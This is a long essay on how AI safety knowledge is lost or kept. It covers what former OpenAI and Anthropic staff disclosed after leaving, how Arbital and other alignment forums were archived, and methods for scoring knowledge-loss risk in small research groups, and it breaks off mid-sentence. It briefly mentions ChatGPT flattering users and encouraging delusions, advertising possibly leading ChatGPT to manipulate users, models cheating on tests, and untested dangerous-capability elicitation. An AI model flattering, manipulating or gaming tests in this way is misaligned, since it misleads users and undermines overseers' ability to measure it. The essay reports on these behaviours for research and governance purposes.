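Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI's Superalignment team in a thread on X. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His former colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published a 165-page paper, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. It sets out a path from GPT-4 to AI far more capable than people, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

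Miles Brundage wrote an essay about leaving OpenAI, and William Saunders testified to the Senate. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, started a newsletter. Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to reporters and commented on LessWrong.

Two more researchers left on the same day in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a farewell letter (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*).

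| Writer | Main kind of content | Also includes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Judgments | Facts about decisions | His team sometimes had to fight for computing power |
| Aschenbrenner | Forecasts | Appeals | A path from GPT-4 to superintelligence |
| Kokotajlo | Facts about decisions | Judgments | Some staff believed Microsoft had released a model without proper testing |
| Brundage | Judgments | Appeals | No leading laboratory is ready for AGI |
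| Adler | Appeals | Technical results | Companies should test specially trained versions of their models |
| Saunders | Appeals | Facts about decisions | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 |
| Hitzig | Judgments | Appeals | Advertising could lead ChatGPT to manipulate its users |
| Sharma | Judgments | A list of his technical work | "The world is in peril" |
| Coxon | Judgments | Facts about what staff believe | Executives express more fear in private than in public |

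Some of these classifications are debatable. Saunders's testimony, for example, could also go under facts about decisions. But none of the nine is mainly technical, partly because contracts restrict what former staff may disclose and partly because of the form of the writing. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma's letter mentions research on AI flattery and on defences against bioterrorism, but readers wouldn't expect a farewell letter to explain how to do that research.

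Even the detailed proposals may draw little on the writer's old job. Hitzig suggests that users could help govern their own data, and describes MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether to share their health records with researchers. Someone who had never worked at a lab could have found that example. Adler's newsletter is similar. He published 12 posts between April and August 2025. Judging by their titles and summaries, at least four argue for a new policy or practice, one reports his own experiment, and none is mainly about how OpenAI made its decisions.

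### A technical case: testing the most dangerous version

Adler's *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* concerns a weakness in how companies test for dangerous abilities. A general-purpose model may do badly on a biology test because it has had no special training in the subject. A tester can find out what the model could do for a determined attacker by fine-tuning a copy (training it further on biology tasks) and repeating the test. Suppose the ordinary version scores 40%, the fine-tuned copy scores 70%, and the company treats anything above 60% as dangerous. If the company tests only the ordinary version, it will wrongly conclude that the model is below the danger level.

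Adler wrote that only OpenAI had promised to test such specially trained versions, and that he found little evidence it was doing so. He relied on published reports, so an outsider could have made the same comparison. His time at OpenAI mainly helped him know what to look for.

Kokotajlo recalled in a comment on the post that when his team was starting this kind of testing in 2022, he had warned that it would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. His colleagues agreed, he said, but chose weaker methods for the time being. Almost three years later, fine-tuning still wasn't standard. A new tester who inherited the weaker method might assume somebody had judged it good enough, when the people who chose it had meant it to be temporary.

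The published record supports part of his account. OpenAI acknowledged in its first Preparedness Framework that fine-tuning might draw out a model's abilities better, but his account of the 2022 conversation itself relies on his memory.

OpenAI dropped its promise in April 2025. Safety experts disagreed about the revised framework as a whole, though some praised its clearer risk categories (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI still ran fine-tuning tests later that year on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone could download and retrain. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, seven of them about drawing out the model's abilities. OpenAI took advice from METR and other outside reviewers into account when it ran the experiments.

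METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline. A later model's score on that test could therefore determine whether OpenAI placed the model in the "High" risk category.

An outside researcher would learn more usable detail from METR's review than from Adler's post. There is also no good reason to credit the post with OpenAI's decision to run the tests, because testing was an obvious precaution for a model that anyone could retrain.

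Former staff can also produce new technical knowledge by applying old skills to public products. When ChatGPT began flattering users and encouraging their delusions in 2025, Adler tested it himself. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he pointed out that OpenAI had not run the right tests to catch the problem. His experiment required no confidential files, and others with access to ChatGPT could try something similar.

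### A governance case: Saunders's testimony

The most significant inside information in the sample is about security. William Saunders told senators that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

He gave no dates and didn't describe the weaknesses. That was sensible, since the details might have helped a thief, but it meant outsiders couldn't tell how serious the problem was or whether OpenAI had fixed it. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could have investigated.

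Saunders also said that key members of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get resources. Kahn had already reported the shortage, citing anonymous sources, but Saunders made the claim under his own name before Congress.

Other parts of the testimony drew on public information. Saunders had left OpenAI in February 2024, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, and he testified that September. He discussed a new model, announced by OpenAI only days before the hearing, that had reached gold-medal level in a programming competition he had trained for as a student. He could explain why that impressed him, but he had no special access to the model.

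Saunders asked Congress for whistleblower protection, a clear point of contact for insiders, and independent testing before and after a model's release. California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's bill later addressed whistleblower protection, but it is hard to say how much he contributed. The Right to Warn letter, which he attached to his testimony, had already raised the issue. Senators also heard from other insiders that day, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

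### Which claims held up?

Platformer criticized the people behind the Right to Warn letter for giving few specifics. In the New York Times article about the letter, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

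Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the test had bypassed a safety board run jointly by Microsoft and OpenAI, and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time of the test, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

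Kokotajlo's complaint was therefore much stronger than readers could have known in 2024. The New Yorker's reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents.

The same investigation supports Leike's complaint about computing power. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which a Superalignment researcher says most of the team's computing power came from OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the promised 20% had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

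Fortune (2026) reports that two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed some of Coxon's claims within a day. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His agreement is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs correctly, but weak evidence that those beliefs are right.

Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This is probably more useful to an outside researcher than anything in Coxon's post, because Hubinger leads that work. He was able to reveal it without leaving the company.

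### Who writes, and why

Staff who leave happy have less reason to write publicly about their employer's failings. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time before reaching a "breaking point". Someone in his position knows the dispute in detail but may also want to justify their side of it. Brundage, who left on better terms, wrote that OpenAI had offered to support his independent work, and he encouraged others to work there. He also said that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. This complaint carries more weight because he had so little apparent quarrel with OpenAI.

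Money can affect who speaks and how readers judge them. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and argued that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. This makes it less likely that his warning was a marketing stunt, a suspicion he had addressed in his post. A colleague who couldn't afford to give up the equity might have stayed and said nothing.

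Former staff's knowledge of a lab also goes out of date. When OpenAI decided to allow erotic content for adults, Adler gave an interview about a crisis in 2021, when his team found people using the older GPT-3 model for sexual fantasies, some of them disturbing. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* summarizes the interview. The episode may help explain OpenAI's earlier caution, but it can't show how well the company's newer safeguards work. Saunders's description of OpenAI's security also became outdated within months.

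Writers also often leave out the evidence readers need to test a claim. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear privately. He could hardly name them without betraying their confidence. Repetition can make such claims look better supported than they are. Fortune (2025) noted that much of the information in one large compilation of concerns about OpenAI had already appeared in the press, so a reader who counted both the compilation and the earlier coverage would count the same evidence twice.

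### Writing or joining another organization

Leike used both routes, with different results. In his resignation thread, he told the public that OpenAI's safety team was short of computing power, but the thread contained nothing that another researcher could build on. At Anthropic, he helped produce a new weak-to-strong study with public code. His colleagues there could also ask him questions every day and learn skills that aren't in the thread or the study. Only those colleagues could learn from him this way, while anyone could read the thread, including regulators and OpenAI's remaining staff.

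When colleagues leave together to found an organization, they can take the whole group's knowledge with them. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with other colleagues in 2020 to start Anthropic, so they could keep their working relationships as well as their individual skills. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His post may influence politicians, but unless he changes his mind, no other laboratory will gain his experience of training large models.

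A government job would let former staff use their experience to benefit the public without publishing it. In 2026 Collin Burns, first author of OpenAI's original weak-to-strong paper and later a researcher at Anthropic, was reportedly in line to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Commerce Department changed its mind during the hiring process. It reportedly chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

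## How is the content of closed forums, wikis and mailing lists saved?

Much early writing on AI alignment, like a resignation letter or newsletter, stays readable only while somebody runs the site that hosts it. Before companies and universities employed many people in the field, its few enthusiasts argued on mailing lists, blogs and wikis, often run by volunteers. Unlike a journal article, which many libraries may hold, a forum thread may exist only on one server that somebody has to keep paying for.

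### How fast do web pages vanish?

Link rot is the failure of web links as pages move or vanish. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) measured it for the Pew Research Center in *When Online Content Disappears*. They randomly sampled almost a million pages that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, had collected from 2013 to 2023, about 91,000 from each year. In autumn 2023 they tried to open each one. They counted a page as inaccessible if its domain had stopped working or its server returned one of nine error codes, such as "404 Not Found".

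A quarter of the pages were inaccessible. In 16% of the sample, the page was gone but the rest of the site still worked, and in the other 9% the whole domain had failed. Of the pages collected in 2013, 38% had gone, which at a constant rate would be about 4.5% a year. But 8% of the pages collected in 2023 had also gone, within months of their capture. Some pages evidently vanish quickly while others last for years, so a group that copies its website a year after closing may already be too late to save part of it.

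These rates are for the web as a whole, and alignment sites may do better or worse. The test was also lenient, because it counted a page as accessible even if it loaded too slowly or its content had changed completely, which *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) calls "content drift". According to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, its Wayback Machine has rescued only about 15% of the dead pages.

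### Arbital

Arbital, which Alexei Andreev started with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2015, was meant to be a better Wikipedia for explanations. The site would find out what a reader already knew, then put together a series of pages to teach the rest. Its main subject was AI alignment, but the team later concentrated on mathematics because it thought a site about alignment alone would not be widely respected.

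Arbital's mathematics project failed, according to *What's up with Arbital?*, because many people wanted to read explanations but few would write them. At its height Arbital had about a dozen regular writers. The team tried turning it into a place for debate, then gave up in 2017. Andreev arranged to hand the software and other intellectual property to MIRI.

By then the site held a large amount of alignment research. Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, and Nate Soares and Paul Christiano had also contributed. Some pages explain terms that researchers still use, such as corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its developers correct it.

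Arbital stayed online but became steadily harder to use. Nobody could log in or create an account, the search function broke, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, described the site as "slowly rotting away" in a comment reproduced in Gwern's *Proposal*. A slow Arbital page would still have counted as accessible under Pew's test.

One contributor had asked the Arbital team for a copy of the data and was told it would be too difficult. A volunteer, emmab, then downloaded the public pages without the team's help and published them in *Arbital Scrape*. A reader noticed that this copy lacked a long dialogue about inductive reasoning. By June 2019, emmab's *Arbital Scrape V2* had restored missing pages and repaired the mathematics. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, also offered a copy of Arbital. These copies let people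 read Arbital's pages for almost six years without relying on its failing website.

### Moving the pages

In 2025 the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public content to LessWrong. This import and an earlier copy by emmab show how much work a migration takes.

The first step is to capture the pages. Saving them as they appear on screen is easy, but it loses information that the site's software uses without displaying. emmab saved the raw data for each page, then wrote a program to turn it into ordinary web pages, so mistakes in the conversion could be corrected without downloading the site again. Such tools need upkeep. obscraper's *Installation and Getting Started* warns that the program, which copies the blog Overcoming Bias, stopped working when the blog moved to another host in 2023.

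The next step is to convert the site's special markup. Arbital's writers made links by putting a short code in square brackets, such as "1zq" for a guide to Bayes' rule. They marked notes with double percent signs and used other codes for mathematical formulas. If the conversion program doesn't recognize a code, readers see the code itself. In one copy of a page about Arbital's plans for debate, for example, the codes for a note and a table of contents appear in the text. LessWrong's version of the page turns the note into a footnote.

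Some errors are harder to spot. A reader of *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a reading list LessWrong published after the import, found that a term in a category theory article had apparently lost its plural "s" where there had been a link. Readers can guess a missing letter, but a missing symbol could change the meaning of a formula.

Whoever moves the pages must also keep track of who wrote them. *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016) still has both editors' names and its original date on LessWrong. Earlier versions of a page are easier to lose. In emmab's raw data, the entry for *Arbital* (Andreev, 2015), the site's description of itself, has a dated list of changes, but its edit history field is empty. A reader can learn that Soares edited the page on 6 July 2016, but not what he changed. On a page that defines a technical term, the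 earlier wording might show when its author changed his mind.

Because papers and forum posts elsewhere still link to arbital.com, someone has to match each old address to a new one and keep paying for the old domain so that it can redirect readers. The LessWrong team promised to do this once Yudkowsky had approved the new version. Links between the imported pages need checking too, and a reader soon found a broken one on the reading list.

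A saved comment can stop making sense if it is separated from the passage it refers to. Arbital's data format has fields that identify this passage. If an import drops them, readers can't tell which section a comment such as "this section is confusing" is about. A later edit can cause the same problem if it removes the passage. One member of the LessWrong team thought wiki pages should display comments less prominently than posts do, because more of the comments would be out of date.

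Finally, the people moving a site must choose what to leave behind. LessWrong took only public material from Arbital, which had also offered private areas and whose writers talked on the messaging service Slack. Leaving out private conversations protects the people who took part, but those conversations may be the only record of why a page took the form it did.

### Which features were lost?

LessWrong rebuilt some of Arbital's features for general use. Others work only on the imported pages, in a limited form that nobody can edit.

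| Feature | Purpose on Arbital | After the import |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Different accounts of one subject, shown as tabs | Rebuilt |
| Claims | Statements to which readers could assign a probability | Rebuilt from a similar feature that LessWrong once had |
| Summaries | Short previews of a page, written for different readers | Rebuilt |
| Paths | A series of pages to read in order | Imported pages only |
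| Prerequisites | What a reader should know before starting a page | Imported pages only |
| Page speeds | Faster or slower explanations | Imported pages only |

The features in the last three rows were central to Arbital's original aim of fitting explanations to each reader. A researcher can still see how they worked but can't use them to write a new course on LessWrong. This may not be a great loss. A commenter on emmab's first copy guessed that Arbital's special features added at most about 30% to the value of its text. Nobody measured this, and Arbital never had enough writers to test the features properly.

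### SL4, the Agent Foundations Forum and LessWrong

Three other collections of early alignment writing had different fates.

SL4 was a mailing list where, in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky and others discussed AI far more capable than people. Its messages survive in a public archive on the list's own website. An archive like this doesn't have to be converted to new software, but all of it could go offline if its domain lapsed. Former subscribers may still have the emails they received, though an outsider would have to find those people and ask.

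MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum held technical posts on subjects such as logical induction. Its posts moved to the AI Alignment Forum, where they appear alongside newer research and people can still reply. Andreev later thought he should have tried to bring the forum to Arbital to gain users, but that move would have left its posts stuck on a failing site too.

LessWrong has moved its content several times. It relaunched on new software in late 2017, according to the EA Forum's history of the site. Before the new version took over the old address, its developers asked established users to vote on the move and promised in *Leaving beta* not to break existing links. They then used the old site's visitor statistics to check that they had covered the links people followed.

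LessWrong's wiki took more manual work. *wiki.lesswrong.com is live* had announced an earlier move from the commercial host Wikia. The team later imported 573 of the wiki's pages, with 266,000 words, into the rebuilt site. A program did the first part of the import, but people had to merge 111 pages with newer ones on the same subjects. Until they did, each of those pages showed only the newer text, with the old text in its history.

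One person went through about 600 wiki pages to choose what to import. He admitted he would have made mistakes, and a reader soon found one, a missing page on adversarial processes. The reader could point it out because the team had kept the old site available. Pages such as the LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles* are still at a separate address.

Much of this material now depends on one organization, Lightcone Infrastructure. It built both the 2017 version of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. An active organization with paid staff is a safer host than an abandoned website, but if Lightcone ran out of money, Arbital's pages, the Agent Foundations posts and LessWrong's own archive would all be at risk. emmab's copy of Arbital is therefore still useful, even though LessWrong's version is better.

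### The 1996 email

Some people don't want old discussions to last. In 1996 Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, sent an offensive email about race to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in using technology to transform human life. The email resurfaced in January 2023, and Oxford investigated him. He had written to a fairly small group when few people would have expected strangers to search their messages decades later.

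The email is also a good argument for keeping a complete record. Bostrom had become director of an influential institute, so people had a legitimate interest in what he had written about race. The university's investigation is part of the history of FHI's last years, and a historian would need the original message and the replies. If authors could remove whatever embarrassed them, the archive would make early researchers look wiser and kinder than they were.

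Most people on an old mailing list never became public figures. A student who wrote something foolish in 1996 and then left the field has much more to lose from a searchable archive than the public has to gain. Researchers may also stop writing down their doubts and failed ideas if they expect strangers to read every message in a permanent archive. MIRI's staff said they thought more freely in closed meetings.

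emmab put the copying program on GitHub after learning the terms of Arbital's licence, but a licence to copy text doesn't show whether contributors still want their names on it. The raw data also include the names of the 25 people who had liked Arbital's description of itself. Their likes were public in 2016, but they may not have expected the list to outlast the website.

An author may also object to a particular host. TurnTrout wrote in *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because of its standards of discussion and the health of its community. He copied all 120 of his posts to his own site. Authors can do this with their own writing, but they don't own the replies other people wrote.

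An archive can keep a complete copy without publishing all of it at once. It could hide the messages from search engines, remove the names of private individuals, or let historians apply for access. PARC's old files reached the public only after someone sifted through them under a nondisclosure agreement. These measures work less well for a mailing list because every subscriber received a copy. They would stop an employer from finding a message by chance, but a determined critic who knew a former subscriber could still get it.

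### Can anyone still find and understand it?

A new researcher is unlikely to read hundreds of imported pages to find the few she needs, and Arbital's pages had no fixed reading order. The LessWrong team chose about 20 to start with, arranged them with the help of paid test readers, and later published a list of 38. The selection reflects what the LessWrong team found valuable. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed it, and it may differ from what the authors thought most important.

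People searching for a subject can miss pages that use an older term for it. One article on the list is about the "context disaster", in which an AI system behaves well during training but not in a new situation. Researchers now call this misgeneralization, so the list gives both terms.

The remaining pages are harder to find. LessWrong ranks its wiki pages by how many people like them, and one reader complained that this buried some heavily used subjects.

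Even a page that is easy to find may mislead a reader who doesn't know which parts its author still believes. Updating the text would help that reader but make it harder for a historian to see what researchers thought in 2016. LessWrong set a higher standard for edits to the best imported pages, especially those written in one person's voice, which helps the historian. Lenses could help both readers, since someone can add a modern account in a new tab without changing the original. But Gwern warned that wikis with several versions of each page usually have too few editors to maintain them, and gave Arbital as an example.

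## How can a small research organization keep what it knows?

Volunteers rescued Arbital's pages only after the site had begun to fail. A group that prepares earlier can still ask the people who did the work about it. But it can't record everything, so it needs to know whose departure would do the most damage.

### How many people could a project lose?

Abram Demski put the truck factor of his work on the tiling problem at one, meaning that it would stall if he left. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated truck factors for software projects from records of who had changed each file. They gave each developer a degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

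DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number everyone else made. A developer counts as an author if their DOA is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest DOA for that file.

Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it ten times, and Ben changes it five times. Ana scores about 5.46 and Ben about 3.34, or 61% of her score. Ana therefore counts as the file's only author, even though Ben made a third of the changes.

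The program then removes whoever is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed. Of 133 popular projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) is a larger study of what happens when those people leave. It covered 1,932 projects, of which 57% had a truck factor of one and 25% a truck factor of two. In 315 projects, all the key developers had left at some point. Only 128 of these (41%) survived, meaning that someone new became a key developer.

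One new person was enough in 86% of the rescues, and 64% came within a year of the key developers leaving. In just over half, all the rescuers had contributed to the project before those developers left. This suggests that a small group gains a lot from having even one extra person who partly understands a project.

A private alignment project would probably do worse than 41%, because a group's internal tools have no outside users with a reason to save them. Anyone could download the code in the study, and about half the rescuers who answered a survey had stepped in because they used the software themselves.

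The estimates are also rough. Avelino and colleagues asked developers on 62 projects whether their project would be in trouble without its key people, and those on 27 said it would not, mostly because they thought others could take over. The method treats all files as equally important. The estimate for Homebrew, a program that installs other software, dropped from 250 to 2 when the researchers left out its thousands of installation recipes. One developer objected that the real danger was losing institutional memory, which no program could measure unless all of a project's communication was public.

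*Knowledge Islands* (2024) describes a tool that maps where knowledge of code is concentrated. A group can use software like this to check its own code, but it will have to assess the rest of its work by hand.

### Scoring each job

The truck factor doesn't consider how likely anyone is to leave. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government power company, began using a method that does in 1999, when it was worried about retirements. Kosilov (2011), in *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment*, sets out its two scales:

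| Score | When the person expects to leave | How hard the person would be to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Within 2 years | Unique, undocumented knowledge that takes 3–5 years to learn |
| 4 | Within 3 years | Critical knowledge with a little documentation or overlap, 2–4 years to learn |
| 3 | Within 4 years | Important knowledge that is documented or that colleagues share |
| 2 | Within 5 years | Procedures that a newcomer can learn in under a year |
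| 1 | In 6 years or more | Common knowledge |

Managers multiply the two scores. If the result is 20 or more, they should act immediately and set deadlines. At 16, they should make a plan to replace the person. At 10 to 15, they should start thinking about how to fill the job. Below 10, they only need to decide whether to fill it.

Other nuclear organizations use similar methods. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, South Africa's state power company, includes a risk matrix that also scores the position. The International Atomic Energy Agency's updated guidance, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), adds a step in which managers map the skills of the whole organization as well as assessing individuals. The document describes its advice as expert opinion.

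The evidence that scoring works is thin. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Knowledge Retention* reports that TVA assessed more than 2,000 positions, but supports its claims of success mainly with anecdotes. In one, managers feared losing an engineer, "Ron", but then found that two or three colleagues knew each of his systems nearly as well, so they could focus on other employees.

TVA uses a voluntary survey to find out which staff might retire, and about 80% complete it. It says the answers don't affect decisions about individuals. A ten-person group would find it harder to make that promise convincing, because a researcher who hopes for a new contract may not want to tell her director that she is applying elsewhere. The group could instead use contract end dates to see who might leave.

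### An invented group of ten

Consider an imaginary alignment group that studies how AI models deceive people. Nine of its ten members have contracts that end within two years, so all nine score 5 for leaving on TVA's scale, and the group can't use the scale to decide whose knowledge to save first. The last column uses shorter time periods: 5 for leaving within six months, 4 within a year, 3 within two years, 2 within three years and 1 for later.

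| Role | Knowledge at risk | Expects to leave | Difficulty of replacement | TVA's scale | Shorter scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Why the training code uses its settings | In 5 months | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Evaluations lead | How models cheat on the group's tests | In 10 months | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Theorist | Unpublished proofs | In 18 months | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Operations manager | Accounts, suppliers and grant deadlines | In 4 months | 3 | 15 | 15 |
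| Dataset manager | Which labels are unreliable | In 10 months | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Four junior researchers (each) | Parts of shared projects | In 18 months | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Director | How the group chooses projects | No plans to leave | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under TVA's scale, the group must act immediately for three people at the same time. With the shorter scale, it can start with the engineer, then plan for the evaluations lead.

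To find its truck factor, the group lists the 12 tools, datasets and lines of research that it most needs to keep going. Only the engineer could continue four of them, only the evaluations lead another three, and only the theorist another two. At least two people could continue each of the remaining three. Losing the engineer would stall four items, and losing both her and the evaluations lead would stall seven, which is more than half, so the truck factor is two. If the engineer taught a junior researcher to maintain two of her tools, the truck factor would rise to three.

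Neither method flags the director, who maintains none of the 12 items and has no plans to leave. But directors can fall ill or quarrel with their board, so the group should treat any score of 5 for difficulty of replacement as a warning, however long the person expects to stay.

Both methods can also miss the risk that people will leave together. For example, the evaluations lead and a junior researcher might seem able to cover for each other until both join the same start-up.

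### What does each practice save?

Once the group knows which jobs matter most, it can choose how to protect what the people in those jobs know. The costs below are rough estimates for the imaginary group, assuming each employee costs $150,000 a year, or about $3,000 a week.

| Practice | What it saves best | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership of a project | Skill, and knowing whom to ask | $15,000 a year for half a day a week of a second person's time |
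| Overlapping appointments | Skill | $12,500 for a month of double pay |
| Recorded explanations | Habits that people can describe or show | $1,200 for two days' work |
| Decision log | Reasons for choices, and failed experiments | $9,000 a year if everyone spends 15 minutes a week on it |
| Exit interview | Facts that nobody has written down | $3,000, including writing it up |
| Data and code deposit | Files that others can reuse | $3,000 per project |
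| Open licence | Permission to reuse those files | Little, unless ownership is unclear |
| Shared control of domains and accounts | Access to files and websites | $600 a year, plus fees |
| Named successor | Unfinished work and outside contacts | $1,800 a year for three days of meetings |
| Closing budget | Time to finish all of this after income stops | $112,500 for three people for three months |

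Developers surveyed by Avelino and colleagues most often named documentation as a way to cope with losing key people, in 36 answers, compared with 15 for an active community and 10 each for automatic tests and readable code. These are the opinions of people who maintain software for strangers. The main author of one project, homebrew-cask, had already left without causing trouble. A remaining developer credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to explain the project's rules to newcomers.

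People learn a skill through practice as well as from documents. TVA had a steamfitter, "Byron", who could judge whether a pipe had corroded inside by tapping it with a particular wrench and listening. TVA filmed him doing it and had him coach several colleagues, who could try it themselves while he corrected them. The alignment group's engineer could coach a colleague in the same way during a few real training runs. A month's overlap would give her time to do this with her successor, but the group would have to hire that person before she left.

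Exit interviews work better with specific questions. TVA asks departing employees what they would tell a replacement if they had only one day, and what they had to learn the hard way. It also asks which sounds or readings might seem to indicate a problem but are "actually routine", a question Kosilov reproduces. The training engineer could answer by listing the odd results she has learned to ignore. TVA's interviewers first collect only a list of topics, then return for details on those that matter, so the employee doesn't have to explain what colleagues already know.

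Arranging account access takes little effort but is easy to neglect. Avelino and colleagues found that 19% of the new maintainers they surveyed had trouble getting access to their project's main repository, sometimes because the old maintainers had disappeared. Only lack of time was a more common obstacle. FHI could not update its website in its last two years. At least two people should be able to manage every account, and the group should own its domain name and pay for it several years ahead.

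An open licence lets other people continue the work without having to find its owners and ask permission. The group shouldn't openly license prompts that make models produce dangerous instructions, but it could deposit them with an archive or another safety group that controls who may see them.

### NASA's unread lessons

Storing knowledge doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. NASA has run an online database of lessons from past projects since 1994, and it cost $782,000 to operate in one year, according to the trade publication GCN (2012).

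NASA required managers to share lessons regularly, but congressional auditors found that only 23% of the managers they surveyed had ever entered one in the agency's database (Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002)). Managers found the database hard to search, and some were too busy to contribute or reluctant to discuss past mistakes. The auditors' report, GAO's *NASA*, found that most managers could not identify any lessons that had helped their project.

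The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 projects that had begun since 2005. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*, 57% of them had used the database and 43% had contributed to it. The managers complained that it was outdated, awkward to use and short of information relevant to their work. A larger share had contributed than in 2002, but this may not have been an improvement, because the two surveys covered different groups of managers.

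Members of a ten-person group can ask one another instead of searching a database. Their records matter most, and vague entries do the most harm, after the group has closed and strangers are reading them. The group could test its log by asking a newcomer to repeat an old experiment from it while the original researcher is still there. If the newcomer gets stuck, the researcher can add what is missing. Such a test might have revealed the laser builders' unwritten rule about where to put the capacitor.

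### Planned endings

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for reducing risks from advanced AI and for other causes, is closing in a more orderly way than FHI or Microsoft's laboratory did. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the people running the fund explains that its managers had decided to step back. They thought donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants, so they chose to close the fund instead of handing it to new managers.

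When the closure was announced, the fund's parent organization, EA Funds, had already opened a new fund for AI projects with much the same scope, so applicants could go straight there. This timing is the most useful part of the example. Some of the old managers also planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere, so their experience of judging applicants wouldn't be lost. But a grant fund is easier to close than a research group, because it has no half-finished experiments.

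Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, closed at the end of July 2025. Its website doesn't give a reason or show how much notice the staff had, so it's unclear whether the institute planned its closure. But it left its work in good order. The website still has its research agendas and a long list of publications, arranged by subject, with staff authors marked. The list includes working papers that no journal had published, some of them on how to design AI systems that let people shut them down.

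The site also points readers to other organizations and offers email updates about any future work that continues the institute's mission. Readers can see which questions remain open, but the site is less helpful for learning which approaches the staff tried and abandoned.

### Could AI assistants keep the records?

An AI assistant that transcribes meetings and searches a group's files could make a decision log much easier to keep. It might also help with NASA's problem, since a researcher could ask a question in ordinary words instead of guessing the terms an earlier colleague had used. The automated researchers at Anthropic already write down their failed methods for one another.

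Such an assistant could also add errors to the record. If it summarized a tentative guess as a decision, the people who could correct the mistake might be gone by the time someone read the summary. The group should keep the original notes or transcripts and ask the people involved to check the summaries while they still remember the meeting.

Confidentiality is harder to manage. An assistant that can search everything may show a visiting student a colleague's salary or something that a company shared in confidence, so it needs the same limits on access as the person asking. Members may also speak less freely if they know that a machine is recording them. If the group stores its archive with a supplier, it could lose the whole archive when it stops paying.

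AI can also make the truck factor misleading. Estimates like Avelino's assume that people understand the code they submit. If an AI system wrote most of the code, a project might appear to have three experts when nobody understands it well. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates this problem.

### What could a funder require?

Funders can insist on practices that are cheap and easy to check. A grant agreement could require the group to:

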